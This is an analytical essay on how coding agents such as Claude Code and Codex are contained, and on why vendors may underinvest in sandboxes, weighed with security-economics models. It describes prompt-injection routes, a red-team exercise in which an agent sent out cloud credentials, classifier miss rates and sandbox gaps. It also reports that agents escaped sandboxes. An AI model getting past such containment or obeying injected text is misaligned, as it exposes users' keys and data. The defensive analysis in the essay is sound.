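# Why developer tool vendors underinvest in containing autonomous coding agents

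## Coding agents and the means of containing them

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by itself, running commands and changing files as well as suggesting code. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A developer installs one on a laptop, describes a task in ordinary language and lets it work. Some vendors, the firms that ship these tools, also make the AI model the tool runs on, while others buy access from a model provider.

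Containment means technical limits on what an agent can read, change or contact, whatever it tries to do. The vendor decides how much containment to build and how much to turn on by default. These decisions matter because an agent without limits can do nearly anything on a computer that the computer's owner can.

### The agent loop

A model only produces text, and a surrounding program, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses. The smallest is about a hundred lines long and gives the model a single tool, a shell, which runs typed commands. Its only safety controls are limits on cost and the number of steps. Its reported scores on a standard test of bug fixing are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size, though the scores come from different models. So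 a vendor can apparently leave out most of the safety machinery and still have a tool that fixes bugs.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how the parts of OpenAI's tool work together. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model may request a tool call, such as running a command. The harness then runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer without requesting a tool call. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

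In an ordinary job, a developer tells the agent that a test in the billing code is failing and asks for a fix. (A test is a small program that checks another program.) The model requests a test run, and the output gives a file and a line number. The model then requests the contents of that file and proposes an edit, which the harness writes to disk. The second run fails because a library is missing, so the agent downloads one from a public registry and installs it. The third run passes, and the agent reports that it has finished.

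Every one of those commands ran with the developer's own authority. Codex by default runs with the permissions of a real user and "can do everything the user can do", writes Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, which is why OpenAI puts a further boundary around its commands. On a laptop with no such boundary, the agent fixing the billing test could also reach:

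- **Source code.** Every project on the disk is open to it, including those that have nothing to do with billing.
- **Keys.** These include the files that log the developer in to other machines, and passwords that programs keep in their settings.
- **Cloud accounts.** Amazon's command-line tools, for instance, can keep credentials in a file in the home folder. Whoever reads it can use the developer's servers and databases, sometimes including the ones that serve customers.
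- **Publishing rights.** A stored token may allow its holder to change a shared code base, or to release a new version of a package that strangers then install.

The billing test needed only one folder and one download, but Claude Code can also control a browser using the user's logged-in sessions and connect to outside services under the user's identity, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

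### Three sources of harm

The agent can make a mistake, such as misreading the request or running a cleanup command in the wrong place. In an unconfirmed complaint on GitHub, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a Codex customer, lasertiger, put the cost of one such episode above $10,000. The complaint shows the kind of loss that can happen without an attacker. Better models do not clearly reduce the problem. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that more capable models make fewer errors but are also better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. It reports that Claude models have broken out of a sandbox to finish a task.

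Prompt injection does involve an attacker, who plants text in a file, web page or message that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. In the billing example, the text might be in the README, the file that introduces a software project to newcomers. Scanning for malware does not help much, since the harmful part is a sentence in English. Training the model reduces the risk. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over a hundred attempts. The second figure is more worrying because an attacker who plants text in public places can keep trying.

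An agent can also install malicious software. A library can run its own code during installation or when a test first loads it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists a variety specific to AI, in which the model invents a plausible package name and the package that actually has that name is malware. Once such code is running, it no longer depends on the model, so even a model that resisted every injected instruction would give no protection against it. Developers ran this risk long before agents existed. Anthropic's engineers remark that the typical user already installs packages from untrusted sources several times a week.

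A stolen key looks the same whichever of these routes it took, so Prasakis treats the agent itself as the adversary, whatever the reason for its behavior. This rule is sensible for designing a boundary, but it works less well for safeguards that judge actions one at a time, because those depend on a person or model recognizing that a particular action is wrong.

### Approval prompts and permission classifiers

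An approval prompt asks the user to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Claude Code launched with approval prompts as its main defense. The agent could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. A developer can use these prompts to stop an obvious mistake, such as deleting a database.

An approval prompt shows the user a command, but the danger often lies in what the command sets off. A request to install a library looks the same whether or not the library is malicious, and one approval covers everything the library's code then does. Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as the prompts multiplied. Its usage data showed users accepting about 93% of prompts, though most of the requests were presumably harmless. A prompt also doesn't help if something runs before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January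 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that allowed this, and it has since fixed them.

A permission classifier is a model that reviews the agent's proposed actions and allows or blocks them in the user's place. Codex has one called Auto-review. According to OpenAI (2026), Codex sends the planned action and recent context to a second agent, which can approve low-risk actions, or riskier ones that the user has sufficiently authorized. Unlike a user, the classifier does not become careless through boredom, and it can take into account what the user wanted. Deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it but alarming if the user asked for a bug fix, and a fixed rule about folders cannot distinguish these cases.

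It also misses things. Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions before they execute. It may catch far fewer when the harmful request seems to come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes can't detect such an attack, because the instructions appear to be the user's own. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped it.

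Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, says that the checks in Claude Code and Codex appear to work well but still rely on a model judging each action correctly. He adds that cheaper models, including those that run on a developer's own machine, make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection.

### Sandboxes and virtual machines

Written instructions are weaker still. Many projects keep a file of them for the agent, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* describes an instruction there to stay out of a folder as only a preference. A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces around the commands an agent runs.

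In the operating-system version, the computer starts each command with reduced permissions, and every program that the command starts inherits them. This inheritance makes the method useful against malware. If the agent runs the billing test in a sandbox and the test loads a malicious library, the library's code runs in the sandbox too. macOS and Linux include suitable mechanisms. Wiesen reports that Windows had no suitable one, so OpenAI had to build its own from special user accounts, access lists and firewall rules.

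How much a sandbox protects depends on what the vendor puts inside it. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the manual page for Claude Code's sandbox, describes the limits that apply once a user turns it on. Commands can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added, and they have no direct route to the network. They can still read most files on the machine, including those containing login keys and cloud credentials, and they inherit any secrets in the tool's environment variables (settings that a program passes to the programs it starts). Users can close both gaps if they know about them.

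Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands, so a sandboxed agent can still act outside it in several ways. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers, the add-on programs that connect an agent to other services, run with the user's full access. In January 2026, Bolin described the same arrangement in Codex, where the sandbox covered the built-in shell tool and MCP servers had to enforce their own guardrails.

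A virtual machine isolates an agent more strongly than an ordinary sandbox because it is a simulated computer with its own kernel, the core of an operating system. An ordinary sandbox shares the host's kernel, so malware that exploits a flaw in that kernel may escape onto the laptop. To escape a virtual machine, malware would have to break the software that runs the simulation, which offers much less to attack. Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Cowork, its agent for office workers, on the reasoning that people who cannot read shell commands should not have to approve them. The virtual machine has access to the folder the user has chosen and a settings folder, and the user's credentials stay outside it.

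This protection has drawbacks, which are fairly serious for programmers. OpenAI considered using the disposable virtual machine that Microsoft supplies with some editions of Windows, but rejected it because Codex needs to work on the developer's actual files with the developer's actual tools. In the first version of Cowork, the agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. Willison and his colleagues at Prime Radiant, a software company, have released prototypes with the same design for Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Pi. Corporate security teams also complained that their software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine.

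No boundary is perfect. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that escaped its sandbox through a chain of vulnerabilities and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Even a perfect boundary would not protect what is inside it, so an agent confined to the billing project could still ruin that project.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

A sandbox can separately restrict which files a command may read or change and which other computers it may contact. If a vendor restricts only files, the agent cannot damage the rest of the disk, but it can send out anything it can still read. If the vendor restricts only the network, the developer's keys stay on the laptop, but the agent can delete the developer's other projects or change a program that the developer later runs outside the sandbox with full network access.

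Prasakis describes the two limits as boundaries. One separates the agent from the host machine and protects the host. The other separates the agent from the rest of the world. It keeps the developer's data from leaving and protects strangers from an agent that somebody has turned against them.

Limiting network access seems to be harder than limiting file writes. OpenAI's first Windows prototype controlled file writes well, but it restricted network access through settings that ordinary programs respect and a hostile program could ignore. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory", and OpenAI redesigned the sandbox largely because of this weakness. The new version runs commands under a separate user account whose network access the Windows firewall can block, but it asks for administrator rights during setup.

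Useful work also tends to require restoring some network access. The billing agent needed a library, so somebody had to let it contact a package registry. An outside researcher told Anthropic that files could leave Cowork through Anthropic's own service, which was on the list of approved destinations. The company now regards approving an address as allowing everything a program can do there. Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach can limit the damage. In the Prime Radiant prototypes, a program outside the sandbox adds the key to each approved request, so the agent can use the service without seeing the key. A sandbox on the laptop can't keep the files an agent reads from going to the model provider, because the model has to process them.

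### Anderson's thesis

Engineers know how to build all four safeguards, so the remaining question is why a vendor would or would not pay for them. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that computer insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives", contrary to the common view that better technical measures would solve it. He expected trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails. Coding agents seem to fit this pattern, since the vendor writes the sandbox while the keys and customer data belong to other people. But Anthropic and OpenAI also run these agents on their own systems, so they would suffer some of the harm from a badly contained agent themselves. Anthropic says that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service.

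## How far containment has lagged behind autonomy

Anderson's argument could explain a shortage of containment, so the first step is to establish whether one exists. Containment can lag behind autonomy in availability, when a vendor lets its agent run commands for months before shipping any sandbox. It can lag in default settings, when the vendor ships a sandbox but leaves it off. It can also lag in use, when developers leave the sandbox off or disable it, and in quality, when a running sandbox doesn't cover everything it should.

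These lags can have different causes. A company that has built a decent sandbox and leaves it off isn't short of engineers.

### Five tools compared

The table covers sandboxes that a vendor supplies for the developer's own computer. It leaves out agents that run on the vendor's servers and cases where developers themselves put the whole tool inside a virtual machine or a container (a lighter kind of isolated environment).

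| Tool | First ran commands | Built-in sandbox | On by default? | Can an administrator require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | February 2025 (preview) | October 2025 (preview) on macOS and Linux; none on native Windows | No | Yes |
| Codex | April 2025 | April 2025 on macOS; Windows later | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor | November 2024 | October 2025 on macOS | Yes on macOS, as of 2025 | Yes, as of 2025 |
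| GitHub Copilot | February 2025 (preview) | October 2026 (general release) | Not in the Copilot app, as of September 2026 | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | June 2025 | June 2025 | No, as of 2025 | Yes, as of 2025 |

Cursor is a code editor built around AI. The entries for Cursor and Gemini CLI describe the tools as of 2025, and their defaults may have changed since.

GitHub took the longest to release a sandbox. Copilot's agent could run commands in early 2025, and GitHub made its local sandbox generally available about twenty months later, on October 7, 2026 (GitHub, 2026). The Copilot app offered it by September 23. The general release covered Windows, macOS and Linux at no extra charge.

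Claude Code went about eight months without a sandbox. Anthropic introduced one as a research preview in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) and urged other AI companies to consider adopting the technology. In November 2025 Anthropic listed Windows support as planned, but according to the company, Claude Code was still running commands unsandboxed on native Windows in October 2026. Windows developers who want the sandbox have to run Claude Code inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows.

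Codex is the main counterexample. When OpenAI released the command-line tool in April 2025, Willison (2025) found that its sandbox on macOS used a little-known program built into the operating system. On Windows, however, when Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, users had to choose between approving nearly every command, even ones that only read files, and letting the agent run everything without restriction. By June 2026, OpenAI's documentation described a native Windows sandbox. In November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows.

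Both Anthropic and OpenAI found Windows harder to sandbox than other platforms, so part of the delay is technical. But OpenAI and GitHub have now shipped Windows sandboxes, which makes Anthropic's remaining gap harder to explain by technical difficulty alone.

### What agents could do in the meantime

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of how fast the agents improved. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, the month Claude Code's sandbox appeared (Mazeika et al., 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

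The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Over the same period, Claude Code's sandbox stayed optional and gained no native Windows version, while Copilot's sandbox went from nonexistent to generally available.

The comparison is loose because much of the work in the index isn't programming, and a high score doesn't show that an agent does more damage. A high score does suggest that people can give an agent longer jobs and check on it less often. Approval prompts work only when somebody is there to answer them, so they become less useful as jobs get longer.

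### Sandboxes that start switched off

Codex runs commands in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, these commands can write only to the current workspace and temporary folders, and they have no network access. If the folder has no version control, which would make edits easy to undo, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode. Web searches also default to a stored index maintained by OpenAI, so the agent sees fewer live pages where an attacker could plant instructions. Crosley's *Complete Codex CLI reference*, which covers version 0.172.0 and was updated in late November 2026, still describes commands as running in an operating-system sandbox.

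Turning all this off takes one flag. OpenAI gave it a long name that begins with "dangerously", and then a short alias, "yolo".

Claude Code's sandbox, by contrast, is off until the user runs a command to open a settings panel and picks a mode, and that choice applies only to the current project. To cover every project, the user has to edit a settings file. GitHub (2026) describes the sandbox in Copilot's app as also off by default, with a switch in each project's settings that affects only new sessions. This takes little work, but the developer has to know that the switch exists and remember it for each new project.

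An employer can remove that burden. GitHub lets companies require the sandbox and set policies that developers cannot weaken. Anthropic's managed settings can turn the sandbox on for everyone and stop Claude Code from starting without it. With that second setting, Claude Code won't start on native Windows, so a company must move its Windows developers to WSL2 or exempt them. OpenAI also supports organization-wide limits on sandboxing and approvals. These controls don't help freelancers or small firms that have nobody to write the policy.

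Vendors contain agents more firmly on their own servers than on developers' laptops. Anthropic announced the optional sandbox for laptops alongside a web version of Claude Code that runs every session in an isolated sandbox and keeps git credentials, which give access to a developer's shared code, outside it. OpenAI runs its cloud version of Codex in containers and removes the user's secrets before the agent starts work.

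Vendors may isolate agents more strictly in the cloud than on laptops partly because they take more care of their own machines than of their customers'. Isolation is also easier in the cloud. A cloud machine starts empty, so isolating it breaks nothing, whereas a laptop is full of tools and logins that the developer wants the agent to use. Vendors can still turn on a sandbox by default on a laptop, as OpenAI does with Codex.

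### Claude Code's change of default in August 2026

Anthropic changed a default in 2026, but the new default was auto mode, a permission classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview in March, and it became generally available in July. On August 14 it became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026* (2026). Documentation from November lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data.

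A second model now makes most of the decisions that approval prompts used to leave to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps:

1. Tools that only read or search go ahead without review, and so do edits to files inside the project.
2. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and errs toward blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the classifier looks again and reasons at length before deciding.

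The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't influence the classifier's decision, and the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker's text would appear. The second stage makes the classifier much more convenient to use. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

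The drawback is that more dangerous actions get through. The 83% catch rate for overeager actions comes from only 52 cases, which implies about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed change is not clearly permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

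The classifier judges a command before it runs, based on the command's text and the conversation so far, while a sandbox limits what the running program can do. Suppose an attacker has taken over a library that the billing project already depends on. Anthropic's default rules treat installing a project's listed packages as routine, so the classifier may well allow the installation. The library's code would then run with the developer's full permissions unless a sandbox confined it.

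The classifier may stop the agent from deleting uncommitted work inside the project, which a sandbox would allow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in a controlled study, the classifier caught many more dangerous commands than human testers did.

The same announcement reports a less informative test by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. It made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But with all permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 if the evaluators made the same number of attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the classifier had almost nothing left to catch. The attackers had also tuned their attacks against an older model, which probably made them easier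 to resist.

OpenAI also uses a classifier, but as a second layer on top of a sandbox. Codex's Auto-review considers only actions that need approval, such as leaving the sandbox or using a blocked network connection, and all other actions stay within the sandbox's limits. Claude Code's default setup has no sandbox, so an action that the classifier wrongly allows can reach anything the user can. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The August change therefore gave the agent more autonomy by default and a better reviewer than an inattentive user, but it added no new technical limit.

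### What developers' settings show

Defaults matter less if developers override them. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public repositories on GitHub. Each file contains permission rules that tell the agent which commands it may run without asking in a particular project. UpGuard found that:

- 22.2% of the files let the agent delete files without asking;
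- 21.3% let it use a common tool for downloading from and uploading to the web;
- 19.7% let it push changes to a shared code repository;
- 14.5% let it run any Python program, which amounts to letting it do almost anything;
- only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding something.

The sample has serious limits. These files are meant to stay on the developer's machine, and most people keep them out of shared repositories. Developers who publish them may be less careful than average, or may be working on hobby projects where little is at stake. The study also counts files, and one developer can have many. UpGuard's press release nonetheless reported the result as "1 in 5 developers", which the sample can't support.

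UpGuard supposed that these developers published their files because the files held no credentials, but some published files do contain them. IT Brief UK reported on a scan of about 46,500 packages in npm, the main public registry of JavaScript libraries. The scan found 428 of these settings files, 33 of which contained credentials such as access tokens. Some developers evidently publish the files without noticing.

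Anthropic has better data, since it can observe its users directly. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line tool had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic puts rules that allow any shell command at 5%, and rules for running arbitrary Python or similar programs at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing prompts, so it had reason to emphasize them. Still, they suggest that UpGuard's findings don't just reflect careless people on GitHub.

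The evidence shows that many Claude Code users remove the prompts, but neither source measures how many people use a sandbox. A developer who bypasses every prompt may be working inside a container, a sensible arrangement that OpenAI describes in its own instructions. Another developer may approve each command by hand with no sandbox. The evidence doesn't cover Codex or Copilot users.

A repeat of UpGuard's study could partly fill the gap, because Claude Code now saves a project's sandbox choice in the kind of file that UpGuard examined. But when Claude Code saves a setting there, it also configures git to ignore the file. A public sample would therefore tend to miss developers who had turned the sandbox on, and the study would underestimate its use.

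The August change dealt with some of the riskiest settings. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so those commands go to the classifier again, but the rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode. The change did less for people who had chosen to bypass the checks. Anthropic kept a user's own default unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, and starting a session with the bypass flag still overrides the new default.

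### Gaps in the sandboxes themselves

Outside researchers have found weak boundaries in several of these products, and some of the differences in quality are clear from the vendors' own manuals. For example, the products differ in what they do when a sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a Linux machine lacks a required package. In GitHub's Copilot app, the command fails with an error if the operating system cannot enforce the requested limits. Claude Code by default runs the command without a sandbox. Users can change this, but those who don't may believe the sandbox is running when it isn't.

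Anthropic chose the safer behavior for its classifier. The company says Claude Code refuses an action if the reviewing server returns no verdict. So Anthropic knows how to make a safeguard fail safely, and did so for the one it turned on by default. Perhaps it worried that a strict sandbox would stop the tool from working on too many machines, though that matters less while the sandbox is optional.

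Claude Code also allows the agent to retry a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside, which is needed because some ordinary development tools don't work in a sandbox. In manual mode the user normally approves the retry, and in auto mode the classifier does. Bypass mode requires no approval by default. A developer who combines the sandbox with auto mode therefore still relies on a model's judgment about when the boundary applies. Users and administrators can forbid these retries.

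Codex's sandbox has the same weakness over credentials as Claude Code's because, as Wiesen notes, it can also read files almost anywhere on the machine in its default mode, though OpenAI lets users mark particular files as unreadable. Codex's default is safer mainly because its commands start with no network access, and a developer who turns on the network without restricting destinations loses much of that benefit. Copilot's sandbox has separate settings for git and GitHub credentials, and can cover some local add-on servers that Claude Code's sandbox does not.

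Anthropic has improved its sandbox. During 2026 it added a way to keep real keys from sandboxed commands, much like the one in the Prime Radiant prototypes. It also stopped a project's settings from overriding a user's ban on unsandboxed retries. But these improvements protect only the people who turn the sandbox on. When it explained auto mode, Anthropic called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation.

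## What would count as underinvestment

A vendor that ships a sandbox late or switched off may still be making a good decision. Containment takes engineering time and slows developers down whenever it blocks something they need, so some risk is worth accepting. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, illustrate this with a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which would be perfectly secure but useless.

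A vendor underinvests when it spends less on containment than would minimize the total of security spending and expected losses, including losses borne by others. A vendor can therefore choose the budget that is best for its shareholders and still underinvest. The White House Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), called this "rational underinvestment".

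### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb, two accounting professors at the University of Maryland, describe a firm's decision with four quantities:

- **v**, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra.
- **L**, the potential loss, is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one.
- **z** is the firm's extra spending on security.
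- **S(z, v)** is the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z.

With no extra spending, S equals v and the expected loss is vL. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers S, but by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum brings S to zero. The firm chooses z to minimize

z + S(z, v) · L

At the best budget, z\*, the last dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so −S_z(z\*, v) · L = 1, where S_z is the rate at which S changes as spending rises. Another dollar saves more than a dollar below z\* and less than a dollar above it. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the best budget is zero.

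The best budget depends on the shape of S, and Gordon and Loeb worked it out for two families of functions. The first is S = v/(az + 1)^b, where a and b measure how productive the spending is. The second is S = v^(az + 1), under which very vulnerable systems can be so expensive to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing on protecting them. For both families, the best budget is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

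Gordon and Loeb left open whether this limit held for other functions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that for some functions that meet all their conditions, the optimal spending is close to 50% of the expected loss, and that relaxing one technical condition pushes the figure toward 100%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore goes too far when it applies the limit to controls on AI agents and treats any larger budget as over-insurance. Even where the limit holds, it can't reveal underinvestment, because a vendor that spends nothing is below it.

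### A worked example

The simplest function in the first family is S = v/(az + 1). If a = 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 of spending halves the probability of a breach. If v is 0.4 and L is $10 million, the expected loss with no spending is $4 million. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any vendor.

1. An extra dollar lowers the expected loss by avL/(az + 1)². At the best budget this equals one dollar, so (az + 1)² = avL = 0.00001 × 0.4 × 10,000,000 = 40.
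2. Then az + 1 = √40, or about 6.32, and z is 5.32/0.00001, or about $532,000.
3. The breach probability falls to 0.4/6.32, or about 6.3%, which leaves an expected loss of about $632,000.
4. Spending and expected loss together come to about $1.16 million.

Suppose the vendor bears only 5% of the loss, because most of the keys and data at risk belong to other people. Gordon and Loeb didn't model this case, but suggested extending their work with Anderson's on perverse incentives. The vendor does the same calculation with a loss of $500,000. The product in step 1 becomes 2, so az + 1 is √2, or about 1.41, and the vendor spends about $41,000. The breach probability is 28%, and the combined expected loss is $2.83 million. Adding the vendor's spending brings the total to $2.87 million, about $1.7 million more than it needs to be.

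The vendor hasn't miscalculated. Its spending and its share of the expected loss total about $183,000. If it spent $532,000 instead, that total would rise to about $564,000, while everyone else would save about $2.1 million.

A vendor that bears less than 2.5% of the loss spends nothing on containment. The first dollar of spending reduces the total expected loss by $40, so a vendor that bears 2.5% gets back exactly one dollar. With a smaller share, it would lose money on the first dollar, and later dollars reduce the loss by less.

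| Vendor's share of the loss | Vendor's spending | Expected loss, all parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $532,000 | $632,000 | $1.16 million |
| 50% | $347,000 | $894,000 | $1.24 million |
| 25% | $216,000 | $1.26 million | $1.48 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $2.00 million | $2.10 million |
| 5% | $41,000 | $2.83 million | $2.87 million |
| 2.5% or less | $0 | $4.00 million | $4.00 million |

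Most of the waste occurs when the vendor bears a very small share of the loss. A vendor that bears half the loss spends about a third less on containment than it should, but the total cost is only 7% above the minimum. Raising the share from 5% to 25% removes about four-fifths of the waste. If real containment follows a similar curve, a policy could remove much of the waste without making vendors pay for the whole loss.

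The vendor's share should include revenue lost when customers leave or pay less, as well as legal bills. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that bears none of the losses from accidents, which fall on the firms using its AI model. The provider still invests in safety because it can charge higher fees for a safer model. But it may invest too little, since the fees capture only part of the benefit to those firms. The firms would collectively gain by paying for more safety, but they don't because each negotiates separately. The provider's incentive also depends on customers connecting harms to their source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

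### How well the model fits a sandbox

Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can buy security a little at a time, with no fixed cost, but a sandbox isn't much like that. OpenAI had to do a lot of engineering before its Windows sandbox protected anybody. For a small vendor, a fixed cost like this can make it efficient to build nothing.

Fixed costs are a weaker excuse for a large vendor, because the same code protects every customer. Suppose the tool in the example has a hundred times as many users, so that L is $1 billion, and the same spending is just as effective for all of them. The best budget rises only to about $6.2 million. A vendor that bears 5% of the loss would then spend about $1.3 million, which is still far too little. But it would have some reason to spend even if it bore only 0.03% of the loss, so the result that a vendor spends nothing seems unlikely to apply to the biggest firms.

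The assumption of diminishing returns is also doubtful. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) points out that the model suits independent controls. File limits and network limits depend on each other, so the second one a vendor builds may add more value than the first. A vendor that considered each separately could wrongly conclude that neither was worth building.

The Gordon-Loeb model holds the threat fixed, but real attackers respond to defenses. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) includes this response. Depending on the costs, the defender does best to add nothing, to spend enough that attacking is no longer worthwhile, or to spend more while attacks continue. Spending that deters an attack could be worth much more than the Gordon-Loeb model suggests.

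The exact figures depend on the choice of function. With Gordon and Loeb's second family and the same inputs, the best budget is about $393,000. A vendor that bears 5% of the loss spends about $66,000, and the total rises from about $0.50 million to $2.25 million. The gap appears with both functions, but Willemson sees no reason to think that either family describes a real defense. The example shows that bearing a small share of the loss can produce serious underinvestment, but not whether it has done so at any actual company.

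### When better AI leads a firm to deploy less

In the Gordon–Loeb model, the firm starts with a given amount of risk. A company that uses coding agents partly creates its own risk by deciding how widely to use them and what to let them reach. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, builds that decision into a model. The firm here is the customer that deploys AI, and the vendor does not appear. The customer chooses how widely to deploy AI (q) and how much to spend on security (d), and its profit is

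(θ + μ)q − q²/2 − [q/(q + d)] · λqθ − d

θ is the AI's capability, and μ is how well the organization is prepared to use it. The first two terms give the productivity gain, which eventually shrinks because wide deployment is hard to coordinate. The third term is the expected loss, which is the probability of a breach, q/(q + d), multiplied by the damage, λqθ. The severity of a breach, λ, depends largely on containment.

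Capability raises both productivity and damage in this formula. Choi assumes that damage rises because firms with weak controls give more capable systems more access and authority, so a breach does more harm, rather than because capable software is inherently more destructive.

When λθ is greater than 1, the firm does best to set d = q(√(λθ) − 1). Putting this back into the profit formula and choosing the best q gives

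q\* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

An improvement in capability raises q\* through the first term and lowers it through the last. The last term has the larger effect as long as θ is less than λ. When λθ is 1 or less, security spending isn't worthwhile and q\* is μ + θ(1 − λ), which also falls with capability if λ is above 1. So if breaches are severe enough that λ is above 1, the firm deploys less AI with each improvement until capability passes λ, and more after that.

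In Choi's numerical illustration, a healthcare firm has λ = 2, based on the high cost of data breaches in that industry. Its deployment index falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then climbs to 1.68 at a capability of 5. A retailer with λ = 0.71 deploys more at every step. The turning point depends on how Choi scaled the numbers, so the results aren't forecasts for either industry.

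Containment lowers λ. A sandbox that keeps an agent away from cloud credentials limits the damage however capable the agent is. At a capability of 2, cutting λ from 2 to 0.71 would raise the best level of deployment from 1.00 to 2.62. Once λ is 1 or less, better AI never reduces deployment. This is an argument against expecting underinvestment, because if containment lets customers use agents more widely, a vendor that charges by usage has a reason to build it even if the vendor never pays for a breach.

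It is unclear how far this applies to coding agents. An agent on an unprotected laptop had the developer's full authority from the start, so its access can't have grown much as models improved. But developers seem to give agents longer jobs with less supervision, which Choi would count as greater authority. Choi acknowledges that no dataset records how authority varies with capability, and if the two are unrelated, the effect disappears. The model also leaves out attackers' reactions and any help AI gives defenders, such as permission classifiers.

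The model also assumes that the firm knows how severe a breach would be. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, which doesn't suggest that developers are cautiously limiting their use of agents. Some of them may be working inside containers, where λ is low. Others may be unaware of the risk or expect somebody else to bear it. When Choi adds losses to outsiders, the firm deploys more than is best for society, so customers' caution is not enough to solve the problem.

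### What somebody would have to measure

Proving underinvestment by a real vendor doesn't require the whole curve. It is enough to find one step that the vendor hasn't taken and that would save more than it costs, counting everybody's costs and losses. Turning on a sandbox that already exists is the obvious candidate, because the vendor has already paid to build it. An investigator would need to know:

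- how much the step reduces harmful events in ordinary use;
- how much those events cost, including the cost to outsiders;
- how much the step costs the vendor and its users, including the work it blocks.

The vendor's own share of the losses would help to explain underinvestment, but isn't needed to establish it.

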